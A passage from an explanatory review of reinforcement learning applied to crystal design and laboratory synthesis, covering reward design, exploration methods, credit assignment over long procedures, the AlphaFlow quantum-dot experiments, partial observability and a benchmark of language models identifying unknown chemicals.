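| Harder target | 5 g/cm³ | 500 GPa | 2 eV |
| Reward | $e^{-(p-\hat p)^2/\hat p}$ | $\max\left(-\frac{\lvert p-\hat p\rvert}{\hat p},\,-5\right)$ | $e^{-(p-\hat p)^2}$ |
| Reward if DFT fails | −1 | −5 | −1 |
| Time per calculation | about 20 s | about 130 s | about 20 s |
| Failed calculations | at most 0.01% | at most 0.1% | over 20% |

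A perfect crystal earns a reward of 1 for density or band gap and 0 for bulk modulus. For a density target of 3, a crystal with a density of 2 still earns 0.72.

Besides the targets, Govindarajan and colleagues vary two other settings. The agent chooses from either 18 or 30 elements, and the larger set includes metals such as iron that make DFT fail more often. It trains on either one crystal structure or five, with the remaining two held back for testing. Their main benchmark combines the harder targets, the smaller set of elements and the five training structures.

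They tested PPO, DQN, SAC and Rainbow, a version of DQN with several published improvements. Each agent used a neural network that represents a crystal as a graph of neighbouring atoms, and each setting had five training runs.

Density was the easiest property. PPO, DQN and Rainbow all learned to reach the target density, both on single structures and on the main benchmark. Heavier atoms make a denser crystal, so the effect of a swap is easy to predict, and even random fillings give a useful range of scores. However, PPO did not get close to a target of 8 g/cm³ on all the structures. The smaller set contains no element heavier than strontium.

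For bulk modulus, the same three algorithms did well on most single structures but poorly on the main benchmark. Band gap was hard even on single structures, where DQN and Rainbow improved slowly and reached high returns on only some. On the main benchmark, only a few training runs produced any crystals with a band gap above zero, and many of the calculations failed.

SAC learned nothing in any setting, even after tuning. PPO was the best algorithm in ChemGymRL but did worse than DQN and Rainbow on the band gap and mixed-structure tasks, so it isn't the best choice for every chemistry task.

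Some of these failures may come from the task rather than the algorithms. Govindarajan and colleagues assume without proof that every structure can be filled with atoms in a way that comes close to the target. They also never let the finished crystals relax into their natural shape, and many of the crystals would be unstable. This may explain why agents often reached a stiffness of 500 GPa, which is higher than diamond's.

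### Why PPO settles on a band gap of zero

The reward formula explains much of PPO's behaviour. With a target of 1.12 eV, a crystal with no band gap receives $e^{-1.12^2}$, or about 0.29, while a failed calculation receives a 1-point penalty. Most successful calculations give a gap near zero, partly because DFT tends to underestimate band gaps. An agent that learns to avoid failures therefore soon receives about 0.29 per episode.

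To do better, the agent has to try other fillings. Suppose a fifth of these fail and the rest have no band gap. Their average reward is $0.8 \times 0.29 - 0.2$, or about 0.03, far less than the agent already receives. More than a third of the new fillings would have to hit the target exactly for their average reward to exceed its current one. PPO therefore moves towards the safe crystals and stops exploring.

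According to Govindarajan and colleagues, PPO came across high-scoring crystals during training but did not learn to make them. One likely reason is that PPO cannot reuse a lucky episode later, whereas DQN and Rainbow can replay it many times. They also continue to choose some actions at random.

With a target of 2 eV, a crystal without a band gap earns a reward of only 0.02, so agents have less incentive to produce one. But the agents rarely saw a gap above 1.5 eV, so they had few good examples to learn from.

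Govindarajan and colleagues also tried Llama 3 8B, a small language model from 2024, as the policy. They trained it on about 20,000 known crystals and then applied REINFORCE. It reached a fairly good density within a few hundred episodes on a single structure, but on five structures it had not improved after 10,000 episodes. DQN and Rainbow had learned the same density task with their graph networks.

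They did not establish why, but their update rule is a likely cause. The model learned from one episode at a time, without a baseline. When training alternates among five structures, a mediocre filling of an easy structure can earn more reward than a good filling of a hard one, so REINFORCE reinforces the mediocre filling more strongly. Averaging over a batch for each structure would remove much of this problem.

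For band gap, the model failed even on a single structure. Each failed calculation gave it a reward of −1, so it could lower its training loss just by making the fillings that led to failures less probable. The loss fell steadily, as it does when a model is learning, but the model settled on poor crystals.

Later work has tried to generate good crystals more often or score them faster. The review *Generative Models for Crystalline Materials* (2025) describes a method by Chen, Guo and Schwaller that applies RL to a model already trained to generate crystals. The combination reached target properties more often than either RL or the pretrained model alone. *SVGym (SciVerseGym)* (Cao, 2026) replaces DFT with machine-learned models that estimate energies and forces much faster. This allows many more attempts, but the reward then only approximates the DFT result.

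### Rewarding progress safely

A common remedy for sparse rewards is reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards for progress. Careless shaping changes the task. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) discusses an agent that learned to ride a bicycle. The agent got a bonus for moving towards its goal and no penalty for moving away, so it could earn more reward by riding in circles than by arriving.

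Their solution is to give every state a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number that estimates how promising the state is. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives an extra reward of

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Moving to a more promising state earns a bonus, and moving back costs about as much. Over three steps, the discounted extra rewards are

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$$

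Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. If the potential of every final state is zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of extra reward can guarantee this without further knowledge of the task.

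For example, F, G and H combine to form I, so the potential could count a mole of I as 1 and a mole of each intermediate as 1/3. Ignoring discounting, an agent that makes 0.6 moles each of F and G immediately earns a bonus of 0.4. If it makes nothing more, it loses the 0.4 when the episode ends and its return is zero. If it then makes 0.8 moles of I without any E, its return is 0.8, the same as without shaping.

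The guarantee covers the best policy but not the learning process. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained PPO agents to cross a small grid with a strip of lava. A potential based on the shortest safe path made learning faster. One based on straight-line distance didn't, and it more than doubled the number of deaths in lava early in training. Stepping into lava ends the episode, and the potential is zero at the end of an episode. Halfway along the route, this gave the agent an immediate bonus of about 0.5 for stepping into lava, compared with about 0.12 for the best safe step. The bonus makes no difference over a whole episode, but it can still mislead an agent that has just started learning. In a laboratory, a similar potential could for a time reward an agent for ending an experiment by ruining it.

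A potential based on intermediate yield provides reward earlier, but it also requires knowing that yield. The simulator records every mole of F and G, whereas a laboratory would have to take a sample from the flask and analyse it, perhaps at every step.

An estimate might replace some of those measurements. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses an AI model to judge how promising a state is, and notes that the guarantee holds even when the potential is wrong. This is because the extra rewards cancel as long as the value added at one step is the same value subtracted at the next. But a wrong estimate can slow learning, as the straight-line distance shows.

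### Relabelling failures and rewarding curiosity

An attempt that misses its goal can still teach an agent how to reach a different one. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, illustrate this with a task in which an agent flips bits in a row, one at a time, to match a target pattern. With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, so the agent will practically never hit the right one by chance. Their method stores each failed episode a second time, with the pattern it ended on recorded as the target. The agent learns how to reach these patterns, and the network generalises from them to others. DQN solved the task for up to 13 bits without this relabelling and up to 50 with it.

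Relabelling an episode with the goal it actually reached could suit chemistry, where one set of ingredients often leads to several products. If an agent was asked for dodecane and made mostly 5-methylundecane, the episode is a good example of how to make 5-methylundecane. The laboratory must be able to identify the unexpected product, though, which is usually harder than measuring the amount of a known target. In CrystalGym, relabelling would need no extra calculations, because DFT has already computed the value the crystal reached. For band gap, however, most of the relabelled episodes would teach the agent how to reach a band gap of zero. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) notes that relabelling in general still depends on random exploration getting close to the real goal, which becomes exponentially less likely the farther away the goal is.

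Curiosity bonuses reward the agent for finding anything unfamiliar. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) computes the bonus with two neural networks. One has fixed random weights and turns each observation into a list of numbers, and the other learns to predict those numbers. The bonus is the size of the prediction error, which is larger for observations unlike those seen before.

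Many methods that give an agent a bonus for surprises have trouble with noise. The agent may stay in front of a television showing static, since every frame is new. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reduces this problem by rewarding progress in learning instead. Laboratory measurements also contain plenty of noise, and each exploratory experiment uses up material.

### How agents beat Montezuma's Revenge

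Montezuma's Revenge is a well-known game with sparse rewards. To earn the first points, the player has to climb down a ladder, cross by a rope, climb down another ladder, jump over a rolling skull and climb a third ladder to reach a key. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) reports that random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. DQN scored 0 after 200 million frames, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). The first level requires visits to at least 15 of its 24 rooms, according to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026). Measured by how rare its rewards are, the game is harder than any bench in ChemGymRL.

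Salimans and Chen solved much of it with one recorded game. They first placed the agent in front of the key, one jump from the reward. Once it succeeded often enough, they moved its starting point slightly further back in the recording, and repeated this until the agent could play from the beginning. At each stage it had to learn only a few new moves. If one exact sequence of $N$ actions leads to the reward, this method takes a number of steps proportional to $N^2$, while ordinary exploration takes exponentially many in $N$.

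The agent scored 74,500 points, slightly more than the 71,500 in the recording. Training took about 50 billion frames, or 26 years of play at the console's speed. When the emulator sometimes repeated the agent's previous action, its average score fell to 10,000, so it had learned a route more than a general skill.

Go-Explore needed no recording. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) argue that earlier agents lost track of promising places, or failed to get back to them because they kept trying random actions on the way. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the places it has reached, grouping similar screens together. It picks one and restores the emulator to that exact moment, so it never has to repeat the dangerous journey to a distant room. It then plays 100 random actions and adds any new places to the archive.

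The result is a list of button presses that works only if nothing changes. In a second phase, Ecoffet and colleagues used the best sequences as demonstrations to train a policy with a variant of Salimans and Chen's method. The policy could handle randomly repeated actions and averaged 43,791 points, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method under the same rules and 4,753 for an average human. When the archive also recorded the room, position and keys, the average rose to 1.7 million, above the human world record of 1.2 million.

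The same approach worked on a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf. PPO found no rewards in a billion frames. Go-Explore found solutions, and the policies trained on them succeeded in 99% of trials.

A laboratory can copy parts of this approach by keeping an archive of promising procedures and using published syntheses as demonstrations. But it cannot restore the contents of a flask to an earlier state. Salimans and Chen also relied on restoring earlier states when they recorded their demonstration, using a tool that reversed game time so they could correct mistakes.

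Go-Explore can also work without restoring saved states. Ecoffet and colleagues built a version that plays its way back to each chosen place, and it averaged 97,728 points in Montezuma's Revenge with the same extra information about rooms and keys. But it was less efficient, because the agent had to repeat the journey every time. The laboratory equivalent is to repeat a synthesis from its first step with fresh reagents, which may not produce quite the same mixture.

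Chemists have a partial substitute. They can make a large batch of a stable intermediate, divide it into portions and start a new experiment from each one. They could then train an agent on the last stage of a synthesis first, as Salimans and Chen did with the key. But they can use each portion only once, and they can't store a mixture that is in the middle of a fast reaction.

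## Why are long chains of laboratory steps hard to learn?

Most laboratory procedures in RL research involve fewer decisions than a video game. An Atari agent that acts on every fourth frame makes 15 decisions per second, so a five-minute game takes 4,500. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) reports that experienced Minecraft players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to collect a diamond. A ChemGymRL episode lasts 20 steps for reactions and at most 50 for extraction, and a CrystalGym episode lasts four to eight.

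The number of steps in a synthesis depends on how someone divides up the work. Heating a flask to 60 °C can be counted as one decision or as a thousand small adjustments to a heater. The difficulty of learning a synthesis comes from how strongly each step depends on the ones before it.

### Ten steps at 90%

Suppose that a synthesis has ten steps and that each turns 90% of its starting material into what the next step needs. The overall yield is

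$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

If one of the steps drops to 60%, the yield becomes

$$0.9^9 \times 0.6 \approx 0.23$$

If each step in a ten-step synthesis should yield 90% but one yields only 60%, the overall yield falls from 35% to 23%. A chemist who weighs only the final product can't tell which step went wrong, or whether all ten yielded about 86%. Measuring the intermediates would narrow the search, because the yield after five steps should be 59% but will be 39% if the bad step was among them. By repeatedly halving the range in this way, the chemist can find a single bad step with at most four measurements. An agent that receives only the final yield has to vary the steps over many experiments instead.

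Because the yields multiply, a poor step also makes improvements to other steps harder to detect. Restoring the bad step to 90% adds 12 percentage points to the total yield when the other nine steps work well. If the other nine yield only 50% each, the same improvement raises the total from 0.12% to 0.18%, a difference that measurement error could easily hide. An untrained agent does most steps badly, so it gains little from learning to do one of them well. In a game that adds up points from separate rooms, better play in one room adds the same number of points however badly the agent plays the others.

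### Steps that can't be undone

Cooling a flask does not restore a product that heat has destroyed, and adding a reagent is much easier than removing it. Order and timing also matter. In ChemGymRL, an agent trying to make product I uses up ingredients it needs later if it adds the third reactant too early.

In some materials, the effects of earlier steps persist in the structure. Chen and colleagues discuss soft matter, which includes gels and polymer blends. Two samples with the same ingredients can end up with different properties because someone mixed them in a different order, cured them for longer or worked on a more humid day. The samples can also respond differently to the same next action, so a list of ingredients is not a full state in a Markov decision process (MDP). The agent also needs a record of what happened to the sample or an estimate of its internal structure.

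Games can have irreversible steps as well. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes through a small maze onto marked squares but can't pull them. A box pushed into a corner stays there, and the level may become unsolvable, as *PACE* (2026) explains. The whole board is visible and nothing happens by chance, but *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the puzzle is PSPACE-complete, meaning its general form is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory.

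In *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), agents that learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban without a model of the game solved fewer than 60% of levels with four boxes after a billion training steps. A few irreversible moves, such as pushing a box into a corner, can make even a small, fully visible game difficult. But the agents could practise for a billion steps because ruining a level did no harm, and a stuck box was visible. A chemist may work for hours with a mixture without knowing that it is already spoiled.

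### Which step deserves the credit?

Credit assignment, or working out which earlier actions caused a later reward, can be difficult even if every episode ends with a reward. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the example of an agent that must pick up a key long before it reaches a locked door. Picking up the key is valuable only if the agent later opens the door.

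According to the survey, most methods, including Q-learning, give more credit to actions taken shortly before the reward. In a synthesis, the last purification step may therefore get the credit for a pure product that was possible only because of a reagent chosen at the start.

REINFORCE without discounting uses the same return for every action in an episode, whether early or late, so irrelevant actions get as much credit as important ones. For example, an agent might make $H$ choices by tossing a coin. The first toss determines the return, which is +1 for heads and −1 for tails, and the other tosses have no effect. For each toss, the algorithm multiplies the return by +1 for heads or −1 for tails and averages the results over many episodes.

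For the first toss this product is always +1, which correctly favours heads. For every other toss it is +1 or −1 at random, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. After $N$ episodes, the combined noise from the irrelevant tosses has a typical size of

$$\sqrt{\frac{H-1}{N}}$$

compared with a useful signal of 1. With 100 episodes, the noise is 0.3 for ten tosses and about 3.2 for a thousand. To keep it equally small, the number of episodes has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of choices.

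*Agentic ESOpt* (2026) also finds that this part of the variance grows roughly linearly under its assumptions, while *Ranking Policy Gradient* (2019) proves an upper bound that grows with the square of the horizon. No single formula fits every task, because the variance also depends on the baseline, on how the terms for different actions vary together and on which episodes the policy produces (*From Reasoning to Agentic*, 2026). *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) divides the variance into a part that comes from imperfect credit assignment and a part inherent to the task, so even perfect credit assignment would leave some noise.

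### Does length itself make learning harder?

Theorists have argued about whether a long horizon by itself makes RL harder. Jiang and Agarwal posed the question in *Open Problem* (2018). They use the contextual bandit, which has only one decision per episode, as the benchmark, and they cap the total reward of an episode at 1 regardless of its length to make the comparison fair.

The usual measure of difficulty is regret, the total reward an agent loses over $K$ episodes compared with the best policy. For a bandit with $S$ states and $A$ actions, the lowest achievable regret is about $\sqrt{SAK}$. Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that in a task with $H$ steps, the number of episodes needed must grow in proportion to $H$.

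The conjecture was wrong. According to Zhang, Ji and Du (2020), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, other researchers refuted it with an algorithm whose need for episodes grows only with the logarithm of the horizon, although its computing time is exponential. Zhang and colleagues then found an efficient algorithm with a regret of about

$$\sqrt{SAK} + S^2A$$

apart from logarithmic factors, which still include the horizon. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, removed the horizon completely and reached about

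$$\sqrt{SAK} + S^8A^3$$

In both bounds, the first term matches the bandit bound and dominates once there are enough episodes. But with ten states and four actions, $S^8A^3$ is 6.4 billion, so the newer bound guarantees nothing useful until the agent has played billions of episodes. The corresponding term in the older bound is only 400.

Longer episodes add so little difficulty here because the rules are the same at every step, so a longer episode gives the agent more data about the same states and actions. If the rules can differ from step to step, the regret grows by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$ in the worst case. The number of episodes needed for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to $H$, as Jiang and Agarwal had expected for the general case.

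The mixture changes during a synthesis, even though the laws of chemistry don't. An agent that has learned to dissolve the starting material in step one has therefore learned little about crystallising the product in step nine. Each new step brings new states, so a longer procedure usually has a larger number of states $S$, and the bounds grow with $S$. The theorems also assume that the agent sees the state and that there are few enough states to list in a table.

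Long chains are also hard for neural networks to learn because the networks only approximate the values they learn. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) trained standard algorithms on very large sets of recorded experience. On complex, long tasks, their performance often levelled off far below the best possible, even with more data. This is probably because each value estimate builds on the estimate for the next step, so errors accumulate along the chain. Methods that shortened the horizon let the agents improve with more data again.

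### AlphaFlow

*AlphaFlow* (Volk, Epps and colleagues, 2023) tested RL on a chain of real chemical steps. A self-driving laboratory had to grow a shell of cadmium sulfide, one thin layer at a time, around quantum dots of cadmium selenide. Quantum dots are semiconductor crystals a few nanometres wide whose colour depends on their size.

The conventional procedure uses seven injections per cycle. The first is oleylamine, which keeps the dots suspended in toluene. Sodium sulfide and two formamide washes follow, then cadmium acetate and two more washes. Formamide doesn't mix with toluene, so the machine can draw it off along with leftover reagents. The order matters because adding sulfide without oleylamine drives the dots out of the toluene, which ends the experiment. Adding sulfide and cadmium without a wash in between can also damage the dots.

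Volk and colleagues set this up as an RL task:

- **Actions.** The agent injects one of the four liquids, in a fixed amount and with a fixed reaction time. Twenty injections allow about a trillion sequences.
- **State.** The agent's state consists of the last four injections. Volk and colleagues could not measure how much oleylamine covered the dots, and assumed that this short history would be a good enough substitute.
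- **Reward.** After each injection, the machine measures how the dots absorb and emit light. The absorption peak moves to longer wavelengths as the shell grows, a sharper peak indicates more uniform dots, and stronger emission means brighter ones.

The reward depends on how much a weighted sum of these measurements improves as the peak moves. The sum alone would have rewarded skipping the washes, which shifts the peak quickly but damages the dots. The agent gets the reward after every injection, rather than only at the end as in ChemGymRL.

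AlphaFlow learns a model of the experiment and plans with it. A group of neural networks predicts the reward of each possible injection, and a separate model predicts whether the injection will ruin the droplet. Before each real injection, the agent simulates sequences four injections ahead and gives less weight to a reward if the droplet may be ruined before reaching it. It then picks the next injection using the predicted reward and the uncertainty of the prediction, and updates its models with the result.

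The laboratory used 140 droplets of 10 microlitres and made 920 injections. It first tried every possible sequence of three injections, and 45% of these sequences ended the experiment. An agent that explored at random would therefore have lost almost half of its droplets within three steps.

After this training, the agent ran one droplet without exploring. It repeated a cycle of five injections six times, using oleylamine, sulfide, formamide, cadmium and oleylamine again. This sequence omits one wash after the sulfide and replaces both washes after the cadmium with a second dose of oleylamine. The shell grew for all six cycles, whereas with the conventional sequence it stopped growing after three. The absorption peak also moved 26 nanometres further, and the emission was 450% stronger.

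The size of this advantage depended on the age of the starting material. Volk and colleagues had used a diluted solution of dots over several weeks. When they repeated the comparison with a solution less than two days old, the dots kept growing through all six cycles with both sequences, although the agent's sequence still gave brighter dots. The agent also benefited indirectly from earlier research, because they had chosen the reagent concentrations to suit the conventional procedure.

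AlphaFlow also shows why planning ahead matters. The first dose of oleylamine brought little immediate benefit, and its advantage appeared only when the model's predictions extended several injections ahead. In a second set of experiments, the agent adjusted the volume and reaction time of each of the 20 injections, or 40 numbers in total. Changing the first dose did not visibly change the predicted immediate reward, but a wrong dose could end the experiment two or three injections later.

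Volk and colleagues used data from these experiments to build a simulation, in which they compared RL with Bayesian optimization. Bayesian optimization had to choose all 40 numbers at once and found no workable procedure in 100 simulated experiments, while the RL agent found one after four. This comparison favours RL because the agent received feedback after every injection and had collected the data used to build the simulation.

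Later self-driving laboratories have mostly used methods other than reinforcement learning. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists Bayesian optimization, active learning, evolutionary search and multi-objective optimization as common, and notes that language models increasingly serve as interfaces to laboratory software and protocols. Chen and colleagues add that training an RL agent directly on physical experiments is rarely practical. AlphaFlow could train this way because its droplets were tiny, each reaction took minutes at most, and its optical measurements left the sample intact.

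### From single operations to whole protocols

Even a correct procedure can fail if a robot carries it out badly. *RoboChemGym* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a robot arm that handles bottles, flasks, scales and heating plates. Its 20 tasks are based on written protocols, and each has three, seven or eleven operations, such as picking up a bottle, pouring from it or pressing a button. A task succeeds only if every operation in it succeeds.

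The researchers first generated successful movements in simulation and replayed them on a real robot. They also trained policies to imitate such movements and tested these policies in simulation. The best policy used π0, a model that turns camera images and instructions into arm movements.

| | 3 operations | 7 operations | 11 operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replay on a real robot | 85.7% | 69.2% | 54.6% |
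| Replay with arm resets | 87.3% | 79.7% | 70.5% |
| Best trained policy, in simulation | 68.5% | 28.4% | 1.7% |

The plain replays follow almost the same pattern as the ten-step synthesis. If each operation independently succeeded 95% of the time, the success rates would be 86%, 70% and 57%, close to what Li and colleagues measured.

The trained policy deteriorated much faster. Its result on the shortest tasks corresponds to a success rate of about 88% per operation. At that rate, it would complete 41% of seven-operation tasks and 25% of eleven-operation tasks. Longer tasks also involve more objects, which makes each operation harder. Another likely cause is that a slightly misplaced bottle creates a situation unlike any in the training examples, so one small error makes another more likely.

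In the replays with resets, the arm returned to a standard position each time it put down an object. This helped most with the longest tasks, where it kept errors in the arm's position from building up. But resetting the arm would not undo an acid spill. The tests also scored only the robot's movements, so a run counted as a success could still produce a poor yield.

These results show that an RL agent in a laboratory may get a bad result from a good plan because of one clumsy movement. They do not measure how hard credit assignment is, because none of these policies was trained with RL.

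### Subtasks and checkpoints

Hierarchical RL divides a long task between a high-level policy, which chooses the next job, such as running a reaction or separating a mixture, and low-level policies, which carry out the jobs. The high-level policy then makes only a few decisions, and each low-level policy can get a reward as soon as it finishes its job.

Minecraft suits this approach because getting a diamond requires a chain of simpler items. The player needs wood to make a wooden pickaxe, which can mine the stone for a stone pickaxe, which can mine iron ore. After smelting the ore in a furnace, the player can make the iron pickaxe needed to mine diamonds. The version of the task in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) gives a reward for each of 12 such milestones. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* (2021) trained a separate agent for each intermediate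 item and notes that hierarchical methods of this kind had done well in Minecraft competitions.

The full chain can still be difficult. Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4, a newer version of Dreamer, on recordings of people playing Minecraft, without letting it practise in the game. Instructions guided it from one item to the next. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of episodes and an iron pickaxe in 29%, but obtained a diamond in only 0.7%. Earlier agents that could practise in the game had also found diamonds.

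In a laboratory, a checkpoint is a test of the intermediate product before the next step. Suppose that an agent has a 50% chance of getting each of ten steps right. It will complete the chain once in 1,024 attempts on average, which takes 10,240 steps if it always continues to the end. If a test after each step lets it abandon failed attempts, an attempt lasts about two steps on average, so the first success takes around 2,050 steps. If it can also store a good intermediate and repeat only the step that failed, it needs about 20 steps, but it must have enough of each intermediate for several tries.

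Training can use the same effect. Salimans and Chen did this by gradually moving their agent's starting point away from the key in Montezuma's Revenge. *h1* (2025) analyses a simplified model in which an agent learns short chains before longer ones, and finds a similar saving. In this model, gradually lengthening the chain is equivalent to rewarding every correct step.

Good checkpoints are harder to find in chemistry than in Minecraft. The game detects a new iron pickaxe without error, and every new iron pickaxe works equally well. A chemical intermediate can pass a test for yield and still contain an impurity that spoils a reaction three steps later. A checkpoint can also reject a good procedure. In some steps of the second AlphaFlow experiment, the agent chose conditions that temporarily made the absorption peak less distinct because they led to better quantum dots in later cycles. A checkpoint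 that required the peak to improve after every injection would have ended those runs.

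## What can the agent not see, and when is it worth paying to look?

A checkpoint works only if the chemist can tell a good intermediate from a bad one, which is rarely possible just by looking at the flask. A clear, colourless liquid may be the finished product, the unreacted starting material or a mixture of the two. An agent therefore has to act on incomplete information and decide when a measurement is worth making.

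### Belief states

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) has the states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards of an MDP, plus two further parts:

- $O$ is the set of possible observations.
- $B(o \mid s', a)$ is the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$.

The agent doesn't see the state itself. It can keep a belief state $b$ instead, which gives every possible state a probability based on everything the agent has done and observed so far. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule turns the old belief into a new one:

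$$b'(s') = \frac{B(o \mid s', a) \sum_s P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\text{probability of observing } o}$$

The sum is the predicted probability of each state after the action, before the agent makes an observation. The factor in front of it gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that a reaction is finished with probability 0.7, judging by earlier runs, and that a sensor gives the right answer 90% of the time whether the reaction is finished or not. Taking a reading doesn't change the mixture, so the prediction step leaves the belief at 0.7. If the sensor shows "finished", the new probability is

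$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.9}{0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.63}{0.66} \approx 0.95$$

If it shows "not finished", the probability falls to

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.1}{0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.07}{0.34} \approx 0.21$$

Suppose the chemist now waits an hour, and an unfinished reaction has a 50% chance of finishing in that time. The prediction step then raises the probability that the reaction is finished from 0.21 to $0.21 + 0.79 \times 0.5$, or about 0.60, without any new reading.

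Repeated readings help as long as their errors are independent. Two "finished" readings in a row raise the probability from 0.7 to 0.995, and two readings that disagree leave it at 0.7. But an impurity that causes one false reading will probably cause another, and an agent that treats both readings as independent will be too confident.

### Mixtures that look alike

A real flask has far more than two possible states, and very different ones can produce the same reading. This can happen with ChemGymRL's absorption spectrum, which adds up the peaks of everything in the vessel. Consider three invented substances and an instrument that measures at only two wavelengths:

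| | Absorption at 300 nm | Absorption at 400 nm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 unit of X | 1 | 0 |
| 1 unit of Y | 0 | 1 |
| 1 unit of Z | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At two wavelengths, a mixture of one unit of X and one unit of Y gives readings of 1 and 1, and so do two units of Z. If X and Y react to form two units of Z, both readings stay the same throughout the reaction. Measuring at a third wavelength would reveal the reaction if Z's reading per unit there differs from the average of X's and Y's.

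Even when the spectra differ, measurement error can hide the difference. If replacing all of one substance with another changes the reading by only 0.02, an error of 0.01 is as large as the effect of replacing half of it.

*ChemGymRL* gives every substance its own set of spectral peaks. In reality, dodecane and the other hydrocarbons from the Wurtz reaction absorb almost no visible or near-ultraviolet light, so a spectrometer working in that range could hardly tell them apart. A chemist would probably use gas chromatography, which separates the substances before detecting them but takes longer and uses up a small sample.

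The agent's picture of the vessel at the extraction bench doesn't show dissolved substances, so the vessel can look the same after one wash as after two, even though it contains less salt after the second. The picture is also slightly random, because the simulator chooses each pixel at random, weighted by how much of each liquid is at that height.

### What memory can recover

An agent that has counted its washes can tell those two vessels apart, but a policy that uses only the latest picture has to treat them identically. In general, the best policy for a POMDP depends on the whole history of actions and observations, which gets longer with every step. The belief state condenses this history without losing anything that matters for the next decision.

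However, calculating a belief state requires $P$ and $B$, which an RL agent usually doesn't know. Beeler describes a common substitute, giving the policy a sliding window of the most recent actions and observations. Atari agents do this with their last four frames, and AlphaFlow did it with its last four injections. A four-step window doesn't help if the important event happened five steps ago. A recurrent neural network, which passes a set of numbers from each step to the next, can learn to retain older information, but it has to learn which information to retain.

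Well-chosen observations can reduce an agent's need for memory. ChemGymRL's reaction bench shows the agent how much of each reactant is still in stock, so it can tell what it has already added without remembering it.

Another shortcut is to work out how good each action would be if the state were visible, and then average over the belief:

$$\text{choose the action with the highest } \sum_s b(s)\, Q(s, a)$$

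Beeler points out that this rule treats all uncertainty as if it will vanish after the next step. An agent that relies on the rule alone has no reason to take a measurement, because it calculates as if it will soon know everything without measuring.

### How much harder is a POMDP?

The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten actions and ten possible readings, there are 100 combinations per step and ten billion possible histories after five steps. Belief states can also be large, because their dimension grows with the number of possible states. A belief over two states is a point on a line, a belief over three is a point in a triangle, and a belief over a thousand has 999 dimensions.

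Learning can be even harder than planning. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, note that a general POMDP may require exponentially many samples. In the combination lock described earlier, for example, the hidden state is whether every action so far has been right, and without clicks the agent learns nothing about it until the end.

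Gao and colleagues study tasks in which the agent can ask to see the hidden state. They prove that if the states and actions are few enough to list in a table, the number of samples an agent needs to learn any such task grows only polynomially. The option to look therefore removes the worst case, even if looking is penalized. But the result requires a measurement that reveals the hidden state completely, and few chemical instruments come close to that.

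### Identifying an unknown substance

Identifying an unlabelled chemical is a POMDP in which the most important part of the state, the substance's identity, never changes. *ChemDeduce* (Cai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can do this in a simulated laboratory.

The task uses 200 real chemicals, 102 solids and 98 liquids. At the start, the model receives only the sample's physical state and appearance. In each round it either names the substance, which ends the episode, or proposes a test. A simulator run by another language model rejects tests that break the laboratory's rules and works out the results of valid ones from chemical software and expert-checked records. The episode ends after ten rounds if the model hasn't given an answer, but the model isn't told the exact limit.

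Eight tests, each with two equally likely results, could identify one of 200 substances, since $2^8 = 256$. The models' task was harder because they did not have the list of candidates and few tests divide the possibilities so evenly. But some tests have many possible results and can rule out more candidates at once.

Eight models attempted every substance three times. The last column below shows the number of correct answers divided by the number of episodes in which the model gave an answer.

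| Model | Correct | No answer in ten rounds | Correct when it answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.3% | 16.5% | 81% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 60.7% | 17.0% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.0% | 12.3% | 63% |
| GLM-5.3 | 48.8% | 38.0% | 79% |
| GLM-5.2 | 39.5% | 49.5% | 78% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 33.2% | 41.0% | 56% |
| Grok 4.3 | 29.2% | 37.8% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 23.8% | 60.2% | 60% |

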